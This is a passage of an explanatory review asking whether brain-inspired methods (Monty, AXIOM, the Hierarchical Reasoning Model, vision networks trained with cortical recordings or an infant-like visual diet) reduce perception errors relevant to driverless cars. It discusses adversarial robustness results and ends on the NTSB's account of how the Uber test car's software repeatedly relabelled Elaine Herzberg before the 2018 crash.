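To recognize an object, Monty keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one names an object, a rotation and a position on that object. When the sensor moves by *v*, a hypothesis with rotation *R* changes its position from *x* to

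$$x + R^{-1}v$$

which converts the movement from the room's coordinates into the object's. Suppose one hypothesis is a mug with its handle pointing east, and another is the same mug with its handle pointing north. The sensor moves 3 cm east. Under the first hypothesis it is now 3 cm closer to the handle, and under the second it has moved 3 cm sideways, at a right angle to the handle. If the sensor then finds the handle, the first hypothesis gains evidence and the second loses some. A surface that faces the wrong way can lower the evidence for a hypothesis, but a wrong colour can't, so shape matters most.

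Monty can also choose its movements. If the two leading hypotheses are a mug and a soup can, it can send the sensor to where the handle should be, because the two models differ most there. Several modules can vote as well. If one sensor is on what may be the rim of a mug, its module calculates where on the mug a second sensor must be, and the second module checks this against what it senses. With more modules, Monty needed fewer movements and was about as accurate.

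The main experiment used 77 household objects in a simulator. Monty learned each object in 14 rotations, and the researchers then made recognition harder.

| Condition | Objects recognized | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every surface turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

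Random guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. Monty's training included no noise or blue mugs, so this is a good result under a distribution shift, though the shift is mild.

Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a common type of image-recognition network. After learning a single view of each object, Monty recognized about 50% of them at new angles. A transformer with no earlier training recognized about 30% after going through the same views 75 times. After one pass, which is all Monty had, the transformer barely did better than guessing. Another transformer, already trained on 14 million photographs, named the objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging how they were rotated.

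The difference was greatest when the systems learned the 77 objects one after another. Monty's accuracy fell slightly as similar objects accumulated, while the transformer overwrote what it had learned about earlier objects, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

These comparisons favour Monty in some ways. It keeps a separate model of each object, so learning a fork can't damage its model of a mug, whereas a transformer stores everything in the same weights and in this test could not revisit old images. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier model with reference frames and a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting, and that Monty stored about 4 million numbers to the transformer's 86 million. But the computation Monty needs to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it has learned. That is manageable with 77 objects but could be a serious problem in a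 setting with many more, such as a street.

Monty's training took about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the pre-trained transformer's. But nearly all of the transformer's operations went into learning more than 21,000 categories from those 14 million photographs, while Monty learned 77 objects. The ratio is therefore little help in estimating how many operations Monty would need to learn as much.

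Monty has been tested only on rigid, motionless objects, each shown by itself, and never on a task that required changing anything. Its reliance on shape helps it recognize a soup can that has been painted blue, but may not help it recognize a child in a dinosaur suit, because the suit changes the child's shape.

### Adding physics to Monty

People know that two identical-looking cartons can behave differently because one is full. In *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, Goria (2026) gave Monty a problem of this kind. Four simulated boxes had identical surfaces, but each held a weight in a different place that made up 30% of the box's total mass. Touch and vision can't distinguish the boxes, and unmodified Monty got 25% right, the same as guessing.

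Goria added the laws of motion to the program. The program first observed eight throws of each box and estimated where the weight was. Then the simulator threw one of the boxes three times, without a label. For each possible box and orientation, the program calculated how the box should have flown and compared this with the actual flight. It identified 79% of the boxes.

Goria's theory is that recognition and physics belong together in one set of hypotheses. To test this, a comparison system ran the same laws of motion in a separate module. The module identified 68% when it read Monty's hypotheses only once and 84% when it read them again after every throw. The latter was not significantly different, statistically, from the combined system's 79%. On seven household shapes with hidden weights, the combined system scored 78%, compared with 68% for one reading and 77% for repeated readings.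 The improvement came from using the evidence from each throw as it came in. Putting everything in one brain-like structure was one way to do that, as Goria accepts, but an ordinary add-on worked as well and needed far fewer simulated flights.

The program learned only how the weight was distributed in particular objects. It did not learn that thrown objects follow Newton's laws, because Goria wrote the laws in, much as Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum supplied the physics for their stacks of blocks in 2013. It also couldn't have learned how much a carton weighed, because heavy and light objects fall the same way in a vacuum.

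In another experiment, nobody told the program that the boxes differed. It correctly found four types, although it had to revisit stored throws to sort them properly. Given four versions of a mustard bottle, it found nine types, because the differences in flight were too small to distinguish from errors in estimating the bottle's orientation.

### AXIOM: acting to reduce uncertainty

Unlike Monty, which borrows from the brain's anatomy, active inference is based on a theory of what the brain does. The theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that the brain keeps a model of the world, tracks how uncertain that model is, and chooses actions partly to achieve its goals and partly to reduce its uncertainty. For example, a driver might edge forward to see whether anything is coming from behind a parked van.

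The company VERSES AI used this theory to build a program that learns simple video games. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program processes each frame. The program groups the pixels into objects, each a blob with a position, colour and size, and sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. It then matches each object's movement to a shared library of simple patterns, such as falling, sliding or bouncing. Finally, it records the circumstances in which each pattern occurs: which object was nearest, which key the player pressed and whether points followed. This lets the program learn, for example, that a ball bounces when it reaches the paddle.

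AXIOM learns without a neural network or gradients. If none of its entries explains an observation well enough, it adds a new one. Every 500 frames, it looks for entries to merge. Suppose it has lost points once when the ball hit the bottom of the screen on the left, and once when the ball hit the bottom near the middle. Merging those two entries lets it predict that it will lose points if the ball hits anywhere along the bottom edge, including places where the ball has never landed.

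To choose an action, AXIOM simulates the results of many possible sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the highest total, over all its steps, of roughly

$$\text{expected reward} + \text{expected information gain}$$

The information gain is how much AXIOM's estimates would probably change if it carried out the sequence. An object it has never touched is therefore worth approaching early on, even if doing so isn't expected to earn points.

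Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games they made, each for 10,000 steps. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two neural networks that learn from rewards and are known for needing relatively little practice. They also tested AXIOM without the information gain. The table gives the average total score from ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
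| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

The standard AXIOM had the best average of the three systems in six games and tied for best in two. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game, but it came last in Cross and Drive. Those gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since in Drive AXIOM trailed BBF by about five times the standard error of the difference.

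The last column shows that information gain, the part of AXIOM that came most directly from the theory of the brain, did not help overall in this experiment. Removing it raised AXIOM's average in eight of the ten games, and would have given AXIOM the best average of the three systems in nine. Most of the increases are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive are not. Heins and colleagues explain that seeking information led AXIOM into situations that were informative but lost it points. Exploration might help over more than 10,000 steps.

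Merging entries helped much more in some games. Without it, AXIOM's average fell from 206 to 48 in Hunt and from 190 to 45 in Gold. The built-in division into objects probably helped too, as it did for PLATO, but there was no version without it for comparison.

The games suited AXIOM because they consist of single-colour shapes, which are easy to describe as blobs. Heins and colleagues also confirmed that, with more practice, the rivals learned the games on which they had scored no better than chance. When the researchers recoloured the objects halfway through Explode, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they behaved. It coped once the researchers had set it up to identify objects by shape and ignore colour. Most people would recognise a repainted ball without such preparation.

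AXIOM has at most 1.6 million adjustable numbers, compared with 420 million in DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, while BBF takes 135. But planning adds at least 250 milliseconds, so AXIOM is slower overall than BBF, which does no planning.

The company's publicity claimed more than the research showed. The headline of VERSES AI's *VERSES Digital Brain Beats Google's Top AI At "Gameworld 10k" Atari Challenge* (2025) suggests that AXIOM had played Atari games, but Heins and colleagues left those to future work. In June 2026 VERSES AI (2026), which developed AXIOM, announced that it was discontinuing its AI operations. Companies give up products for many reasons, so this is no evidence against the theory.

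### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its two speeds

Some parts of the brain respond to changes almost at once, while others combine information over a longer time. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) applies this idea to a neural network with a fast module and a slow one. The slow module is meant to settle on a general approach while the fast one works out the details. According to *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the fast module updates its internal numbers at every step and the slow module does so once per cycle, so two cycles of four steps give eight fast updates and two slow ones.

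After the network finishes its cycles, an outer loop starts them again from where they left off, so the network can improve its answer.

The network has 27 million weights, far fewer than a large language model, and its designers trained it on about 1,000 examples for each type of puzzle. It solved difficult Sudokus, found paths through mazes and did well on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The network scored 32% when ARC Prize tested it on secret puzzles, a remarkable result for a network of that size in 2025.

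ARC Prize then investigated where the score came from. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score stayed within about five percentage points of the original. The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Each ARC-AGI puzzle includes worked examples, and much of the score also came from training on many altered versions of the examples in the test puzzles. The rules allow this, but it means the network had not learned a general skill and then applied it to new puzzles.

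*Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly describes the later research as suggesting that the gains come largely from recurrence (running the same network repeatedly) and less from the hierarchy of fast and slow modules. It cites the Tiny Recursive Model, a single small network that matches or outperforms the more complicated designs when run repeatedly on its own output.

Recurrence is also brain-like, since the brain is full of loops, but engineers were using recurrent networks decades before this one, and the distinctive claim was about the two speeds. The network is also trained using gradients, so its successes support current learning principles, even if its layout was inspired by the brain.

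The same doubt applies to older brain-inspired programs called cognitive architectures, such as SOAR and ACT-R, which divide the mind into functions like memory, attention and learning. *Advancing Perception in Artificial Intelligence through Principles of Cognitive Science* (Agrawal, Tan and Rathore, 2023) cites a review of several decades of such programs. Theories of the mind shaped the layout of many of them but had little or no influence on how the individual parts worked. Perception often only converted a signal into a standard input for the next part.

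### Emulating a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy the entire brain, so researchers would not have to choose which part to copy or understand common sense to produce it. A good enough copy would have whatever knowledge the original person had, including the knowledge that a child may follow a ball into the road.

This research still has a very long way to go. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. Other researchers turned the fly's diagram into a working simulation by giving every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. The simulation correctly predicted the roles of many neurons in feeding and grooming, so wiring alone explains part of what a brain does. But the simulation's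 connections never changed, so it could not learn.

Eth argued in 2017 that a map of the brain's wiring would not be enough to emulate a human. Much of the brain's processing takes place inside cells and at the junctions between them, on a scale of millionths of a millimetre. Scanning slices of a dead brain can show where the junctions are but can't record their activity. Eth therefore thought emulation was unlikely without very large numbers of probes small enough to observe junctions in a living brain.

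Emulation also needs more computing power than a system that borrows only the brain's principles, because it has to simulate more biological detail. Even a successful emulation would therefore be poorly suited to a car's computer. It would not show whether current learning principles can produce common sense, because its own common sense would come from a human childhood rather than from training on data.

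### Learning from less

One argument for imitating the brain is that people do some things better than most machines. In *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) list weaknesses of current AI and match each to a biological mechanism that might correct it. To reduce the need for huge amounts of data, they suggest Hebbian learning and imitating the way people fit new facts into existing knowledge. To reduce the fragility that adversarial examples expose, they suggest feedback like that from higher parts of the brain to lower ones.

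Amiri Golilarz and colleagues also say that current AI lacks common sense, and mention object permanence, causality and emotional nuance. In a table, they match seven weaknesses of AI to parts or processes of the brain, but common sense is not among the seven. This may be because common sense draws on so much of the brain that there is no single mechanism to borrow.

Monty and AXIOM show that a program can learn from little data when its designers build in suitable structure. Monty begins with three-dimensional space and a method for tracking movement through it, and AXIOM begins with the assumption that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways. Heins and colleagues regard this reliance on hand-made assumptions as AXIOM's main limitation and hope that later versions can find such assumptions in data.

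Since 2025, mainstream models have partly weakened the argument that brain-inspired systems need less data. GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people to learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. AXIOM had 10,000 steps for each of its games, though the two sets of games are too different for a direct comparison. But Astra had already trained on vastly more data than AXIOM or any child. There is still a strong case that brain-inspired systems need less data in total, but they no longer clearly need less to learn something new.

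The argument from continual learning has held up better. When a large model works out the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game, its weights don't change, and what it learns is stored only in its notes and session record. Monty learns permanently, using almost no computation and losing little of what it knew before. A car that could do this might learn about a new type of scooter on the day it first encountered one. It is not yet known whether Monty's method would still work with thousands of kinds of objects, many of them moving or partly hidden.

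Supporters also hope for low energy use, since a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Leadholm and colleagues counted Monty's arithmetic operations, and Heins and colleagues timed each step of AXIOM on a graphics chip, but neither team's experiments measured energy. Operation counts and step times are only rough guides to the electricity a finished product would need.

### Whether anyone has tested them for common sense

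None of these experiments tested common sense directly. Monty recognized objects, AXIOM collected points and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved grid puzzles. Goria's boxes come closest, because the program had to use an object's behavior to infer something it could not sense, but the physics was already built in.

Monty could not take most of the existing tests, because in 2025 it handled only one motionless object at a time. A test in which a ball rolls behind a screen involves two objects, one of them moving. Still, in *The Thousand Brains Project*, Monty's developers Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) expect learning modules to model things at any level of abstraction. According to the underlying theory, the brain uses reference frames even for mathematics and society. If so, a module might one day represent what a child is likely to do next in the same way as it represents the shape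 of a mug. The published experiments do not show how a reference frame for a child's intentions would work.

AXIOM would be easier to test, since it already predicts where objects will go. Researchers could hide one of its blobs behind another and check whether the program still predicted that the hidden one would come out on the other side. The result would apply only to very simple scenes, but PLATO's videos were simple too. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model would need new training for each kind of question, and its puzzles involve no people and hardly any physics.

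Researchers have run many tests of everyday reasoning on ordinary neural networks, which is partly why so many of the networks' mistakes are on record. Brain-inspired systems have no comparable record, so nobody can say whether they would do better or worse. V-JEPA is a borderline case because Garrido and colleagues liken it to predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, but it learns by gradient descent like ordinary networks.

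## Experiments that add features of the brain to vision networks

Monty and AXIOM do not use an ordinary neural network. Some researchers instead keep the network and add one feature of the brain, such as a first layer that imitates the visual cortex or a training signal from a mouse's neurons. This tests more directly whether borrowing from the brain reduces perception errors, because the researchers can train the same network without the addition and compare the two.

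These experiments measure mistakes on noisy or blurred images, after a distribution shift, and on adversarial examples. A method that reduces one kind of mistake may not reduce the others.

### Attacks and adversarial training

Most of the attacks in these experiments are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. The attacker adjusts the pixels to raise the network's error, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower it. In the standard attack, called projected gradient descent, the attacker changes the pixels in small steps and pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than a set limit. If the limit is four brightness levels out of 255, people would hardly notice the change.

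Adversarial training is the main ordinary defence, and it puts this attack inside the training loop. In symbols, it looks for the weights *w* that achieve

$$\min_w \; \text{average} \left[ \max_{|\delta| \le \varepsilon} E(w,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its label, *δ* the change to the pixels, *ε* the limit on that change and *E* the error. The maximum is the attack, and the minimum is ordinary training on the altered images. If the attack takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven times the usual computation.

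### A training signal from mice

In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They counted two photographs as similar if the neurons responded to both in similar ways. Neurons' responses to the same photograph vary between showings, so the researchers trained a separate network to predict the responses and compared its steadier predictions instead.

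They then trained an image classifier on grey versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a two-part error:

$$E = E_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\, E_{\text{similarity}}$$

The first part is the ordinary penalty for wrong labels. The second is a penalty for mismatches between which photographs the network represents similarly and which ones the mouse neurons respond to similarly, and *α* sets the weight of this penalty. If the mouse neurons responded to two photographs in nearly the same way but the network represented them very differently, training would push the two representations closer together.

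With the heaviest noise, the network trained this way got about 50% of the images right, compared with about 20% for the same network trained on labels alone. Li and colleagues also tried scrambled mouse data and similarities taken from another trained network. Both helped against noise, but less than the real data did.

The gain against attacks was much smaller. For each of 1,000 images, the researchers looked for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify it. The median was 0.64 brightness levels for the ordinary network and 0.87 for the one trained with mouse data. The network trained with scrambled data reached about 0.77, so roughly half of the gain did not depend on how mice see. An adversarially trained network reached about 7.4.

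### A first layer copied from the visual cortex

A table of similarities doesn't show which property of the cortex makes the difference. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) built the properties in separately so that they could remove them one at a time. They had noticed that, across 30 existing networks, the better a network predicted the responses of neurons in a macaque's primary visual cortex, the better it withstood weak attacks (a correlation of 0.85).

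Their design, VOneNet, replaces the first block of a standard network with a fixed model of this part of the cortex. The model first applies filters that each respond to stripes of a certain width and angle, in the proportions that neuroscientists have measured in monkeys. It then processes the results in two ways, matching two types of cell. Finally, it adds random noise that grows with the strength of the response, as it does in real neurons. The rest of the network learns as usual.

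The researchers compared it with an ordinary ResNet50, which differs only in its first block, an adversarially trained ResNet50, and a ResNet50 trained on images with specially designed noise and altered textures. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each network classified correctly.

| Network | Unaltered | Noise, blur, weather and similar | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
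| With the model of the cortex | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| Trained on noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

The front end resisted attacks almost as well as adversarial training did, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs far less. But the attacks were weak. When the limit applied to each pixel separately, the largest attacks could change a pixel by one brightness level and the smallest by a quarter of a level, which is finer than an ordinary image file can store. On images with noise, blur or bad weather, which are common in driving, the front end raised accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 13.8 points for training on noisy and retextured images.

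Most of the protection against attacks depended on the random noise inside the front end. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by about 31 points, while accuracy on unaltered and corrupted images rose slightly. But when Dapello and colleagues added the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50, they got less than half of the total improvement. They also kept most of the protection when they switched the noise off during the attack, so the noise had led the later layers to learn steadier features as well as confusing the attacker.

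It is less clear whether the filters have to match a monkey's. When the researchers drew the filters' properties evenly from the biological range, ignoring how common each is in monkeys, accuracy under attack did not fall and accuracy on corrupted images dropped by about one point. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) repeated this comparison on smaller images and reported a relative drop of 8.7% on corrupted ones, which is rather small to support the title's claim that matching is necessary.

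Copying the brain's wiring more exactly doesn't guarantee a gain either. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) tested a network wired according to a map of a fruit fly's visual system. Comparison networks without the fly's wiring were more robust in almost every test. The fly network did need few connections, which might be useful on a small computer but doesn't prevent mistakes.

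### Recordings from monkeys and people

The primary visual cortex responds mostly to edges and stripes. Recognizing whole objects depends more on later areas, especially the inferior temporal cortex. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) recorded from this area in six macaques and trained the late layers of networks to match the recordings (*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*). The closer the match, the more the networks' mistakes resembled people's. The networks also became more robust to adversarial attacks.

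Both improvements carried over to images in a different style, but neither carried over to kinds of objects missing from the monkey recordings. This is a serious limitation for a car, because nobody can show a monkey every object that might turn up on a road, and the engineers of 2020 most wanted help with unfamiliar objects.

*Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, June 2026) comes close to a failed replication for noise and blur. It matched a small network to recordings from early, middle and late areas of the macaque visual system, and tested it on 19 kinds of image corruption, with ten training runs for each version. With the method earlier researchers favoured, performance improved reliably on only two kinds (coarse pixels and JPEG compression), and only when the network was matched to the late area alone. Matching all three areas reliably improved performance on none. A different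 way of measuring the match raised that number to four.

Jain and colleagues also note that in some earlier work, random numbers with similar statistics helped about as much as real recordings from the primary visual cortex. But they credit *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) with gains on 9 of 14 corruptions, using a different network and different images. Their own network got only about 45% of unaltered images right, so it may have been too weak to benefit. Still, a method that works on one small network and not on another is hard to rely on in a car.

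The evidence on attacks is more consistent. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that had learned to match activity in seven areas of the human visual system. Networks matched to later areas withstood attacks better than those matched to early ones. Matching random signals, or real brain activity recorded for other images, gave no such benefit. This suggests more strongly than the mouse experiment did that the content of the recordings matters.

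Shao and colleagues then tried to find out why. Any image is a sum of light and dark waves, from broad ones that carry the overall layout to fine ones that carry texture. People depend on a band of medium-sized waves to recognize objects, and the networks that relied more on the same band almost always resisted attack better (a rank correlation of 0.98). If that reliance were the cause, engineers could train for it directly, without brain scans.

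So the researchers scrambled everything outside this band in a third to a half of the training images. The networks did not get more robust, and some got worse. Pushing them towards the broadest waves helped a little. The near-perfect correlation was apparently a side effect of something the networks had learned from the brain data, which nobody has yet identified.

### Human judgments of similarity

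People can also supply a training signal by answering questions, such as which of a lizard, a dog and a fern is the odd one out. Most people would pick the fern. But *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) describes one network that placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because they have similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

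The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, first adjusted a large vision network to imitate people's answers to such questions. It matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, which is close to how often people agree with one another on these triplets, about two thirds of the time. The researchers then used this "teacher" network to answer the same kind of question about a huge number of new triplets, turning a modest number of human judgments into a very large training set for other networks. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

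Before the extra training, the networks agreed with the majority of people on 36% to 57% of triplets from widely different categories. Afterward, they all agreed on 66% to 69%.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested the networks under distribution shift by training a classifier on some subtypes of a category and testing it on others, as if it had learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then had to recognize a greyhound. Every network improved on all four tests. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, the gain was up to 9.5 percentage points, about as much as methods designed for this purpose achieve. When the classifier had only one example of each category to learn from, performance improved in 32 of 40 cases.

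These judgments come from human behaviour, not from neurons, so "brain-inspired" is a slightly loose description of the method. It is the only method here that teaches a network something people would recognize as knowledge, namely that a lizard has more in common with a dog than with a fern.

### Training that imitates an infant's eyesight

Newborns have blurry vision with little contrast and almost no colour, and it takes years to mature. Networks usually train on sharp, colourful images from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) degraded the training images to match human eyesight at each age, so that training corresponded to the first 25 years of life.

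The program blurs each image less and mixes in more colour as the network's simulated age rises. To adjust contrast, it breaks the image into waves and deletes the weakest ones, deleting fewer at higher ages. The network, its training objective and the underlying photographs are the same as in ordinary training.

One test used pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Adults identify these pictures by shape about 96% of the time. An ordinary ResNet50 did so 34% of the time. A ResNet50 with the infant training did so 83% of the time, but was 4.3 points less accurate than the ordinary network on normal photographs. A milder version of the training raised the use of shape to 70% and made the network slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

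The infant training also reduced errors on degraded images by more than most other methods borrowed from biology. At high levels of noise, blur and bad weather, the network was right about twice as often as an ordinary network. The training also raised accuracy from 11% to 39% under the strongest projected-gradient attack in the tests.

Lu and colleagues tested whether this was just the known benefit of training on varied images. When they applied the same degradations in random order, the network relied on shape less than when the order followed human development. They also tested each degradation alone. Contrast had the largest effect, raising the reliance on shape to 73%, while blur, which earlier researchers had concentrated on, raised it only to 41%.

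*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports a similar benefit on corrupted images for networks trained on unlabelled video, which had blur, dull colours and smooth motion early in training. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods differ in many details.

Lu and colleagues report that their method needed less than a quarter of the computation that adversarial training needs and did better on most kinds of natural degradation. They also report that it did better against "black-box attacks", which don't use the network's gradients. But these attacks were random noise, which isn't aimed at any weakness of the network. Adversarially trained networks still did well against the gradient attacks they were trained on.

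### What more data and computation achieve

More data can produce much larger gains than any of these methods on difficult but unaltered photographs. In 2021 Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, with an ordinary ResNet101. Both got 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test. On ImageNet-A, CLIP got 77.1% and the ResNet 2.7%. The gap is partly artificial, because ImageNet-A is made up of photographs that a very similar ResNet got wrong. Even so, it is much larger than the gain from human similarity judgments, which was at most 9.5 points on the same collection.

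Scale has helped much less against adversarial attacks. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks of many sizes on the small CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how accuracy under attack grew with computation. Their best network, a record at the time, got 74% right when no pixel could change by more than eight levels. They estimated that people get about 90% right on such images, and that matching this would take on the order of 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 300 years. The estimate assumes the methods of 2024. A better method could reduce it a lot, but scaling up the same methods looks impractical.

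Features of the brain could therefore still help. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues suggested combining their front end with adversarial training, as Li and colleagues had already suggested for mouse data. If the gains added up, even a modest one might save a lot of computation.

However, adversarial training already makes networks more brain-like without any brain data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarially trained networks predict neurons in the monkey's primary visual cortex better than ordinary ones do. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) found much the same for versions of CLIP and human brain scans. Some of the features researchers hope to import from the brain may therefore arise in any system that has to withstand small changes to its input. If so, brain recordings would be one way to produce those features,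 but not obviously the way that takes the fewest resources.

Resemblance to the brain is associated with only some kinds of reliability. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* compared many networks and found that those that coped better with distribution shift did not better predict the responses of monkey neurons. Only resistance to attack was associated with better predictions, and only for natural images. According to *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a comparison of 118 vision models by Hoak and colleagues found that the more human-like ones tended to resist attacks better, though this depended on the measure of likeness.

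### People and monkeys can be misled too

These experiments assume that human vision is the standard to aim for. People are much harder to fool than networks, but they aren't immune. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool a group of networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The people had to choose between two categories, and they made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. Turning the alteration upside down before adding it removed most of the effect, so messier pictures don't fully explain the extra mistakes.

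Results from such short glimpses may not apply to driving, where people can look for longer. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, one of which would make a network answer "cat", and asked which looked more like a cat. People chose that copy more often than chance would predict, even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels, though they presumably thought they were guessing.

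These changes slightly bias people's answers in a forced choice, whereas the same kind of change can make a network confidently call a dog a cat. The studies therefore don't show that people are as easily fooled as networks. But they suggest that human vision also picks up some of the faint patterns networks use, which fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that such patterns carry real information.

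Small changes to an image seem to disturb single neurons more easily than they disturb an animal's vision as a whole. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a method for finding the small changes that most alter the response of one site in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex. These sites were about as easy to disturb as units in an adversarially trained network. However, a monkey uses many neurons to recognize a face, and a change that disturbs one site may not affect thousands of others. The stability of animal vision may come from how the brain combines its neurons, and a network that copies them one by one could miss it.

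When a moving pattern swaps black and white at every step, people and flies tend to see it move backwards, an illusion called reverse-phi. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* found that the textures that fooled the fly network disrupted the same simple motion signal as this illusion, so a network that copies an eye closely enough apparently copies its illusions too.

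### Steadier features or common sense

The evidence that brain features help is strongest for small deliberate changes to an image. Data from mice, monkeys and people have all improved resistance to these attacks, though adversarial training usually does as well or better against the attacks it trains for. For noise, blur and weather, the infant training is the most promising, the model of the visual cortex helped little, and the results with monkey recordings conflict. Only the similarity judgments have a good record under distribution shift. Hardly any of this evidence applies to stickers, because most of these attacks change every pixel slightly, whereas a sticker completely changes a small patch.

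Almost all of these tests measure whether a network can name the object in a still picture or compare pictures. A network could do that perfectly in fog and under adversarial attack without being able to predict that a child may follow a ball into the road. Most of the methods make the network's features steadier, so its internal description of a pedestrian changes less when rain or noise changes the pixels. That is useful in a car, but it matches what human vision does before common sense is involved.

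The similarity judgments come closest to common sense, because a network trained on them learns how people group things. Reliance on shape could mislead a network about the child in the dinosaur suit, as it could mislead Monty. A human driver avoids this mistake by knowing that the figure in the suit belongs with children and not with reptiles, which is the type of relation that the odd-one-out questions capture. Nobody has tested the aligned networks on costumes, and even with a correct grouping, the car would still have to predict what the child will do next.

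All of these methods also stay within current learning principles, because they change only the training images, the network's layout or the error that training reduces. Sämann and colleagues class these as acquired causes of weakness, which developers can address. The engineers could have pursued this line of brain research in 2020 without waiting for AGI.

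## Perception failures in driverless cars and what has reduced them

Laboratory vision tests count wrong answers about pictures, but a driverless car can fail in several ways. It can make a perception error, such as missing a pedestrian. It can detect everything correctly but misjudge what is happening. Or its planning software can choose a bad action despite an accurate picture of the scene. Common sense should help most with judging what is happening, so its value on the road depends on how often incidents begin with a misjudgment. US investigators and regulators don't classify incidents this way, but they have described some in enough detail to try.

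### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her.

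| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
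| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past movements and the usual goal of objects with the same label. It gave vehicles the goal of traveling along their lane, for example, but gave objects labeled "other" no goal. Whenever the label changed, the software disregarded the object's earlier movements. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each change the software treated her as a new object that had never moved.

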